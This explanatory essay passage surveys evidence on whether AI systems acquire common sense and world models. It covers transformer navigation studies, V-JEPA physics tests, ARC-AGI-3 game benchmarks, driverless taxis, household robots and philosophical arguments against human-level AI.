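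Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on written directions for taxi rides that gave the start, the destination and every turn. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes after street lengths were slightly altered to imitate traffic, and some from random routes. All of them chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the chosen turns with other legal ones, as if roadworks had forced a detour, and counted the rides that stayed on real streets.

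Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the same kinds of network. The last column shows how many intersections they could identify from the internal numbers at least 90% of the time:

| Training routes | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 0% | 13% |
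| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. Two rides that have reached the same corner and have the same destination should have the same possible continuations, but even the network trained on random wandering met this standard only about half the time. When the team drew the map implied by that network's directions, some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

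Beckmann and colleagues found a good map inside that network. When they edited its internal position to place the taxi at another intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. It made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides, while the taxi is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position can fade until a wrong one takes over. When they artificially strengthened the right pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. So Vafa and colleagues' tests had correctly detected unreliable navigation, but could not show whether the cause was the map or how the network used it. The networks trained on shortest routes, however, did have poor maps.

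The reason random wandering taught more matters for common sense. Someone who sees only efficient routes never learns where a wrong turn leads. The same thing happened with Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on random games played almost perfectly. Most human records resemble the championship games, because people write about sensible actions more often than odd ones such as pouring tea into a cup with a sock in it.

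A network can also predict accurately without learning the correct causes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted their paths well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces involved, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. An accurate description is still useful without an explanation, as Kepler's was in the decades before Newton explained the orbits. But a network that hasn't learned the explanation may fail at a new task that depends on it.

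These are small networks in worlds with exact rules. They show that training on sequences can produce a world model, which some critics had doubted, but they don't show how accurately a commercial language model represents an everyday place such as a kitchen.

### Learning from video

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks text is too narrow a source. In talks, he has compared the amount of text used to train a large language model with the amount of data a child takes in by seeing. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The model's training text is about the same size, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

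The comparison shows that children have a huge source of data that text-only models lack, but not that children need all of it. Most of what a child sees at any moment repeats what they saw the moment before, whereas text contains what writers thought mattered. Children born blind acquire common sense without this visual data, though they still have touch, sound and movement.

LeCun also argues that the method behind language models does not carry over to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next image. A network that must predict each pixel of a tree in the wind wastes capacity on the leaves' unpredictable movements and tends to produce a blurred average of the possible images.

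His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description instead. In the video version, V-JEPA, a network called the *encoder* turns a partly hidden clip into lists of numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, uses them to guess the numbers for the hidden parts. Training reduces the distance between this guess and the numbers computed from the full clip. The encoder can therefore leave out the flutter of each leaf and still record that there is a tree. But it could also make prediction very easy by giving every clip the same numbers. To prevent this, V-JEPA computes the target numbers with a separate copy of the encoder that changes only slowly.

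In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test babies. They showed it pairs of videos that matched except for an impossible event in one of them, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each step V-JEPA predicted the description of the next frames, and the team measured its "surprise" as the distance between the predicted description and the actual one. V-JEPA passed if the impossible video caused more surprise.

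V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each test. A network that predicted pixels and two models that answered in text, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online on every property tested. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but one version was no better than untrained networks at judging collisions. For each system and property, the team used the length of preceding video that gave the best score, so these figures are closer to the best each system can do than to its typical performance.

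Results on a harder test, IntPhys2, suggest that Garrido and colleagues were premature in concluding that this kind of prediction is sufficient for an understanding of intuitive physics. The test's scenes have moving cameras, shifting shadows and more natural obstacles. People get about 96% right. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 52% for V-JEPA 2, a larger successor trained on some 1.7 million hours of video.

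### Through a child's eyes

Su and colleagues tested whether the kind of video was the problem. Babies show some grasp of physical objects before their first birthday, and they don't learn it from instructional videos online. The team trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The network scored 50% on IntPhys2, the score expected from guessing.

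Recordings like these have been enough to teach a network some words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of the three children, paired with what adults said at the time. Nobody labelled the objects. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a small but direct answer to Harnad's problem, because the network had the pictures that the octopus lacked and learned from one child's experience to connect words with what they refer to.

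The failure on physics has several possible explanations. One is a lack of video, since the three children's recordings total only 472 hours, a small part of what even one child sees by that age. But V-JEPA 2 had thousands of times as much video and did hardly better. Su and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the networks lack experience of acting. A baby who pushes a cup off a table knows that she pushed it, while the camera records only a falling cup. The researchers also found that the surprise scores for possible and impossible videos were often very similar, so a little noise could change the result. As with the taxi network, a system may fail the test even though it has some knowledge that it does not use reliably. The study dates from December 2025 and does not cover video systems released since.

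### Which parts of common sense records have supplied

Networks have learned from text much of the common sense that people can put into words, including which things are alike, how people feel about them, and what usually happens to them. The evidence is especially good for social and emotional knowledge, since GPT-4 matched individual people on all seven abstract scales. Networks have also learned from text roughly what the senses convey, about as one might expect from the experience of people born blind, with gaps in the details.

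Training on text and video has so far done much less for physical judgment in unfamiliar scenes. A language model can explain that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a screen, yet the best-known video networks could barely tell when a ball in a realistic scene had disappeared. These experiments also haven't shown that a network will apply what it has learned whenever it matters. The taxi network had nearly every intersection in Manhattan on its internal map, but it sometimes lost track of where it was and so turned into a street that wasn't there.

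## Can machines learn by acting, in games and in the physical world?

In 2026, language models became much better at learning by trying things out, at least in simple computer games. In spring the best models could hardly play an unfamiliar game, but by September one of them needed fewer moves than a typical person. Machines that act in the physical world have a more mixed record. Driverless taxis have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but household robots tested in 2024 and 2025 often failed to fetch an object in an unfamiliar home.

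### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 solved none of the original puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The second version was harder, but by November 2026 the best models scored above 90% on it.

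ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice on very similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 was given grids as numbers, in a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. An AI is told that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to find out what counts as winning and what the keys do by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only the sort of knowledge babies seem to have, such as that objects persist and can block each other. The first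 level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize tried the games on members of the public in San Francisco, about ten for each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the total as 458, which ARC Prize rounds to 500 elsewhere. Nobody saw the same game twice, and ARC Prize included a game in the test only if at least two people had finished every level.

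### Ten times the moves, 1% of the score

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, not on how long it thinks. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 gets 100% for the level, and one that takes 20 gets (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. An AI that needs 100 actions would get 1% by this formula, but in an official run it would get nothing, because ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the median human number of actions on a level.

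Later levels are worth more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that plays the first four levels perfectly but doesn't finish the fifth gets about 67%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the human baseline was originally the second-best result among ten first-time players, which is a high standard to call human level. Luck also affected it, since in at least one level a blind early choice could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now sets the baseline at the median among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. A very fast level can now count for up to 115%, which makes up for a slow one elsewhere. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

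Critics also objected to how ARC Prize presented the results. It announced that people could solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1%. A forum commenter, in *momom2's shortform*, called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. The two numbers do measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. In ARC Prize's published data for the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the AI's scale.

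So the announcement overstated how well people did. But even the gap between 48% and less than 1% is very large, and recordings of the games show that the models were confused. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually failed because they noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching keys for the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus misunderstood what clicking did but still finished the first level in 37 actions, because the level was forgiving. It kept the same wrong idea on the next level and made no progress.

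### From 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives each model's score with ARC Prize's standard software, which treats all models alike, and the highest official score it has received with any permitted software:

| Released or tested in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
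| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists most of the highest scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the last three models.

The same model's scores in the two columns can differ by almost 50 points because the software determines what the model remembers. A reasoning model writes private notes before each move. OpenAI found that the standard software deleted these notes after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move from a list of its past moves and some brief comments. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the private notes and had the model summarize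 old material. On the public games, this raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on 55 unpublished games. Even with the setting for private reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software, compared with 35.2% with the standard software. Those runs can't have had much private reasoning to preserve, so the way OpenAI's software handled the rest of the history must also have helped a great deal.

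Chollet rules out software made for this test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That distinction seems right to me. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and would have done badly otherwise. The higher score is therefore better for comparing models with people. The standard score is better for comparing models with each other, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard settings. However, most people saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that those scores come from two different tests.

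Astra used about 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep learning from fewer tries even after AI could finish the games. The comparison slightly favors Astra, because people earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to hurry but not to save moves, while a model can avoid a move by computing for longer. Astra's 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonuses.

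As Astra learned each game, it noted the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned, in a shorthand it made up for that game. When the researchers let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze with guards, then added one program for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. Marcus called this use of explicit symbols, which he had long argued for, "*extraordinarily* vindicating". In symbolic AI people wrote the rules, whereas Astra found them by playing and replaced the ones that failed.

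Much weaker models can do this too if people build the right software around them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, using a freely available Chinese model on one graphics card with no internet connection. The system tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful programs in files. The model's connection strengths do not change during play, so everything the system learns about a game is in those files and in the text the model is currently processing. The files partly make up for the weakness that gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory. But people designed the system for the competition, so its score is partly due to their work.

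### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

When ARC Prize published its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Within months, the gap between people and machines in that dataset had closed. That removes one reason for thinking AGI has not arrived, but it doesn't show that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize had said from the start that a top score would not be proof, and it still considers the games far simpler than the real world.

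The companies may also have trained their models on similar games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved overall on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, but far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an accident. Such training would make the situations less unfamiliar to the models than the designers intended, but the scores would still be meaningful, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games.

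A fourth version of the test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. It will not address another limit of the games: nothing on the screen moves until the player does, and the player can fix most mistakes with a few extra moves. A robot has to catch a falling glass before it hits the floor, and it can't undo the fall if it is too slow.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform as well as adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. In 1979, the Cart, a wheeled robot he had worked on at Stanford, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs without help.

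Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been finding food and avoiding danger for hundreds of millions of years, and those that saw or moved badly left fewer descendants. Evolution has therefore made us very good at seeing and moving, and we do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and it feels hard because we are not very good at it. On this account, it is easier to build a computer that beats us at algebra than one that can carry a tray through a crowd as well as we do.

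This explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard, and AI's successes in mathematics fit it well. It predicts less well which old skills will be hard for machines. Seeing is very old, yet by 2015 a neural network made fewer errors than a trained human tester at sorting a standard collection of photographs into a thousand categories. The network could learn this without hundreds of millions of years of evolution because people had already labelled more than a million photographs. There is no similar collection of what fingers feel when they pick up an egg. So the age of a skill may matter mostly because old skills are unconscious, and people cannot write down rules for them or easily record examples.

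### Brooks's robots and Cog

Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and much less time to get from insects to people. Rodney Brooks argued from this that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings, so researchers should start by building something like an insect.

The robots of the time, like Shakey in the 1960s, used their sensors to build an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. This was slow, and the plan failed if someone had moved a chair. Brooks left out the map and gave his robots layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors directly to motors. A low layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one could take over to head for something interesting. Brooks wrote in 1990 that "the world is its own best model", meaning that the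 robot did not need a description of the room because it could look at the room again.

His laboratory's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One part of the program found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no signal to the part that controlled the arm. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert grasped it and took it away as if it had found the can itself.

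Herbert was an impressive demonstration of how much sensible-looking behaviour is possible without any reasoning. But it could not have fetched a can from a room it was not in, or remembered which office it had already visited. A creature that responds only to what is in front of it cannot plan a trip to the airport. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, illustrates this limit. The first version, which a company co-founded by Brooks began selling in 2002, bounced around a room more or less at random. In 2015 the company released a version that made a map, which let it clean in straight lines and return to where it had stopped.

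In 1993 Brooks moved directly from insect-like robots to a humanlike one. His team at MIT began to build Cog, which had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. They thought that humanlike intelligence depends on having a humanlike body and on being treated by people as a child would be. Cog learned to follow moving things with its cameras and to reach for them, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky, but these remained separate skills. The team gave the project up in the early 2000s, and Cog went to the MIT Museum. Dreyfus, whose own view of intelligence was close to the team's, wrote in 2007 that the project had achieved none of its goals.

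Cog's failure shows that a body and some contact with people are not enough. It is weak evidence about whether they are necessary, because Cog did not really learn from experience as a child does. A child's experience changes nearly everything she does afterwards, and nobody in the 1990s had a learning method that would let experience change a robot that much.

### Driverless cars

The best evidence about machines acting in the physical world comes from driverless taxis, because they have driven far and American law requires their operators to report crashes. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the taxi company Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with nobody at the wheel. They compared the crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes in which someone appeared to be seriously injured, and 92% fewer that injured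 a pedestrian.

Evidence from outside Waymo would be better. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, which are harder for a company to interpret in its own favour. Over 25.3 million miles there were two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. We can't learn much about deaths from either study, because American drivers have only a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. Even average human drivers would probably have caused no more than one in the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied.

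People still help these cars. When a Waymo car's software cannot determine, for example, which lane is open at roadworks, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers but does not steer. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Some earlier cars needed much more help. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that workers at a rival company, Cruise, had to assist its cars every two and a half to five miles. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis in 2024.

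Waymo's failures are often failures of common sense. Turing's example of the faulty traffic light occurred on a large scale in December 2025, when a power cut put out the lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dead light as a stop sign, and the company says they got past more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to human workers, and so many requests came at once that the workers could not keep up. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic. Human drivers, most of whom had never seen a whole district without lights either, watched each other and took turns.

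The same autumn, schools in Austin, Texas, recorded nineteen cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, several of them after the company had changed the software to prevent it. A person who knows why the bus has stopped expects a child to run out from behind it. But the crash figures show that a machine can handle some situations less sensibly than people do and still drive more safely, because it never gets drunk, tired or distracted.

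### Robots in other people's homes

Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a driver mainly has to avoid touching anything, whereas a household robot has to handle objects all day in homes that are all different.

In 2024 researchers at New York University and Meta tested OK-Robot in ten unfamiliar homes. The robot combined existing networks for recognizing and grasping objects. After someone scanned the room with a phone, it had to pick up a named object and drop it in a given place. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 82% when the researchers tidied up first. Later that year some of the same researchers reported success rates of about 90% in unfamiliar places for five simple tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag. They had collected roughly a thousand demonstrations of each task, and another AI model checked the result so that the robot could try again if it failed.

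These are single steps, and the mistakes add up over a whole chore. At 90% per step, a robot has about a one in three chance of clearing ten things from a table without a mistake. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to do fifty long household chores in a simulated home. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

Companies' videos show much more capable machines, but it is often unclear whether a person is controlling them. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* watched it take five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it. 1X planned to have its staff operate Neo the same way in customers' homes for chores it had not learned, partly to collect examples for training it.

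Robot hands are particularly hard to control. In 2019 OpenAI trained one to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the network controlling the hand had to learn only how to handle the cube. It practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The hand then solved cubes that needed an average number of turns 60% of the time, and the most thoroughly scrambled ones 20% of the time.

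Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well by watching videos of people, because the videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and even with numbed fingertips it feels far more than most robot hands do. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman whose fingertips had been numbed fumbled and took several times as long as usual to light a match, even though she could see what she was doing.

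Most of these robot results are more than a year old, and the models that plan for robots have since improved. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a trial version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. The testers are already adding harder tasks. But good planning is of limited use if a robot can't sense what it is handling, for example whether a plate is slipping as it washes up.

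### Is the problem the design, the data or the hands?

Yann LeCun, whose V-JEPA networks learn from video, thinks the lag in robotics shows that something is wrong with the way the field builds AI. He has argued in talks for years that language models pass bar exams but no robot understands the physical world as well as a cat does, and he was still comparing machines with cats and ten-year-olds in July 2026. He adds that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time anyone asks. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while driverless-car companies have needed millions of miles. LeCun concludes that animals learn a model of the world that lets them predict what their actions will do, and that networks trained on text do not.

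Other researchers think robots mainly lack data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have nothing comparable to the text used to train large language models. That text was already on the internet, but someone has to operate a robot to produce each hour of robot experience. On this view, a language model trained on as little data as robots have would be useless too. Poorly designed hands may also limit what robots can do.

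LeCun's comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours and has spent many of them handling plates, cups and cutlery before she first loads a dishwasher. A new driver has spent years learning how objects move, and teenagers crash far more often than experienced drivers. Cats and children also start with whatever evolution has given them. But the poor results of V-JEPA's successor on realistic scenes suggest that a robot cannot make up for lacking these advantages just by watching videos.

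Letting a person control the robot can show whether its hands are at fault. In 2024 a team at Stanford did this with Mobile ALOHA, a robot with two arms and simple pincers instead of hands. With a person guiding its arms, it could cook a meal, do laundry and load a dishwasher. Its body was therefore good enough for those chores, but it lacked a program that could use the body as the person did. A remote operator would probably fail at lighting a match or sewing on a button, because they can't feel what the robot is touching.

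To test whether the design or a lack of data is the problem, researchers would have to give the same robot more experience without changing its design, then measure how often it succeeds in homes it has never entered. If data is the problem, the success rate should keep rising towards what a remote operator can achieve with the same robot. If LeCun is right, it should level off well below that, with failures concentrated in odd situations, such as a cup with a sock in it.

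The results so far partly support both sides. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms, using about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots along with a lot of other data. The more homes it trained in, the better it did in new ones. After about a hundred, it did nearly as well as a version that had practised in the test homes. This is what one would expect if robots mainly need more varied experience. But LeCun's former colleagues at Meta gave V-JEPA's successor only 62 hours of robot recordings, and it picked up and moved objects in two unfamiliar laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. This suggests a different design can learn from much less robot data, although moving a cup across a table is far easier than tidying a bedroom.

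Four hundred hours is less than 1% of the time a ten-year-old has spent awake. If robots with today's designs still can't fill a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen after 50,000 hours of varied practice with their own hands, it will be hard to attribute the failure to a lack of data.

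## Is there a proof that computers can or cannot reproduce a mind?

Experiments with today's robots cannot establish the limits of all future computers, so several philosophers and scientists have tried to prove by argument that no computer could match a human mind, or that nobody could build one that does in a realistic time. Each attempt has a step that is wrong or unproven. The best argument on the other side is that a computer could simulate a brain. This is a good reason to think a human-level machine is possible, but it relies on an unproven assumption about physics and can't be used to predict when anyone will build one.

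### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no single set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. For any system of axioms and rules, *F*, that a computer could apply and that covers ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to write a statement about numbers, *G*, that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove *G*. That is what *G* means, so *G* is true.

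The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a program could prove exactly the same truths about numbers as a certain mathematician. The program corresponds to some system *F*. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true, but the program cannot prove it. So the program does not match her, and the same reasoning applies to any other program.

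The weak step is the claim that she can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To do better than the program, she must also know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to describe all her own reasoning about numbers, and even careful experts are not known to be consistent. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a set of axioms from which he meant to derive arithmetic. Nine years later Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

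Penrose concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure", as quoted in *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on how people have thought about computing. A sound procedure proves only truths. His conclusion leaves open that mathematicians might be using a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, or an unsound one that seldom goes wrong. A computer could use either, but Penrose thought it unlikely that mathematicians do. He suspects instead that the brain depends on physical processes that no ordinary computer could calculate, but there is little evidence for that.

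The argument would not rule out human-level AI even if it worked. Most people have never heard of Gödel, so a machine could have an ordinary person's mental abilities without being able to judge whether *G* is true.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out human-level AI in another way. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2022, reason roughly as follows:

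1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
4. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.

They conclude that such a machine is impossible, and so is one as intelligent as a crow. They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and in which small differences can grow into large ones.

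Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put more weight on the point that in complex systems, an average over many cases may not describe what happens in any one of them over time. They illustrate this with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a very few players become enormously rich, while the typical player has 52p. Landgrebe and Smith argue that doing well in training on past data doesn't guarantee that a network will do well in a world that keeps changing.

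The first premise is the weakest. A machine can match what a mind does without containing a model of that mind. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, nobody had a model of Lee's nervous system. Evolution produced the human brain without using a mathematical model.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) argues in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* that forecasters may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. An exact copy of one person's mind might need the first kind of accuracy, but a human-level AI only needs to behave as human minds generally do, because it doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

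Landgrebe and Smith's point about changing circumstances is harder to answer, since networks do often fail on unfamiliar material. But people aren't guaranteed to cope with it either. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond suitably to such circumstances "without any preparation". If people do this without a predictive model, a machine may not need one either. If people instead rely on rough models learned from experience, then rough models are good enough. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport similarly objects that Landgrebe and Smith ask for perfection. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is.

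Rapaport also doubts the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith often say that no *existing* or *known* mathematics can model a complex system, which does not show that no future mathematics could. They reply that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is poor because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, while billions of human brains already have human-level intelligence and, as Landgrebe and Smith agree, obey the laws of physics.

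Their predictions have not done well so far. The last part of their chapter on language is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", and ChatGPT came out the same year as the book. In 2026 they predicted that properly designed tests would show that machines cannot cope with material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games counts somewhat against this.

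### Algorithms and living things

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology. A living cell makes its own parts, including enzymes that help build the membranes and proteins that keep it able to make more enzymes. An organism therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, and can set further goals for itself. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people. Jaeger counts the ability to set one's own goals as part of general intelligence and concludes that algorithms are extremely unlikely ever to have it.

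The argument depends heavily on that definition. Where a goal came from doesn't determine how sensibly someone pursues it. A new employee who does only what her manager asks can still show plenty of common sense. She also sets smaller goals along the way, such as finding the key to the stationery cupboard. AI systems that write software already do this when they decide to run a test before changing a program.

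Jaeger's definition also includes using common sense, which he thinks nobody can define in purely formal terms. That is a good objection to programs like Cyc, but a weaker one to networks that learn from examples.

Jaeger is more persuasive about a difference in how organisms and computers work. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the genes carry the instructions for the enzymes that read them, so the instructions and the machinery are much harder to separate. But Jaeger accepts that a computer can imitate self-making processes, and that algorithms may outdo people at particular mental tasks. He denies that an imitation would be a true agent, or alive. He may be right, but a machine could imitate an agent well enough to run a household.

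### The 2024 intractability theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a different kind of claim. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a human-like program could exist. They say they have proved that finding one by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed explodes as the situations become more complicated, much as in Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A tractable method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

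The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that does what a person might do in each situation.

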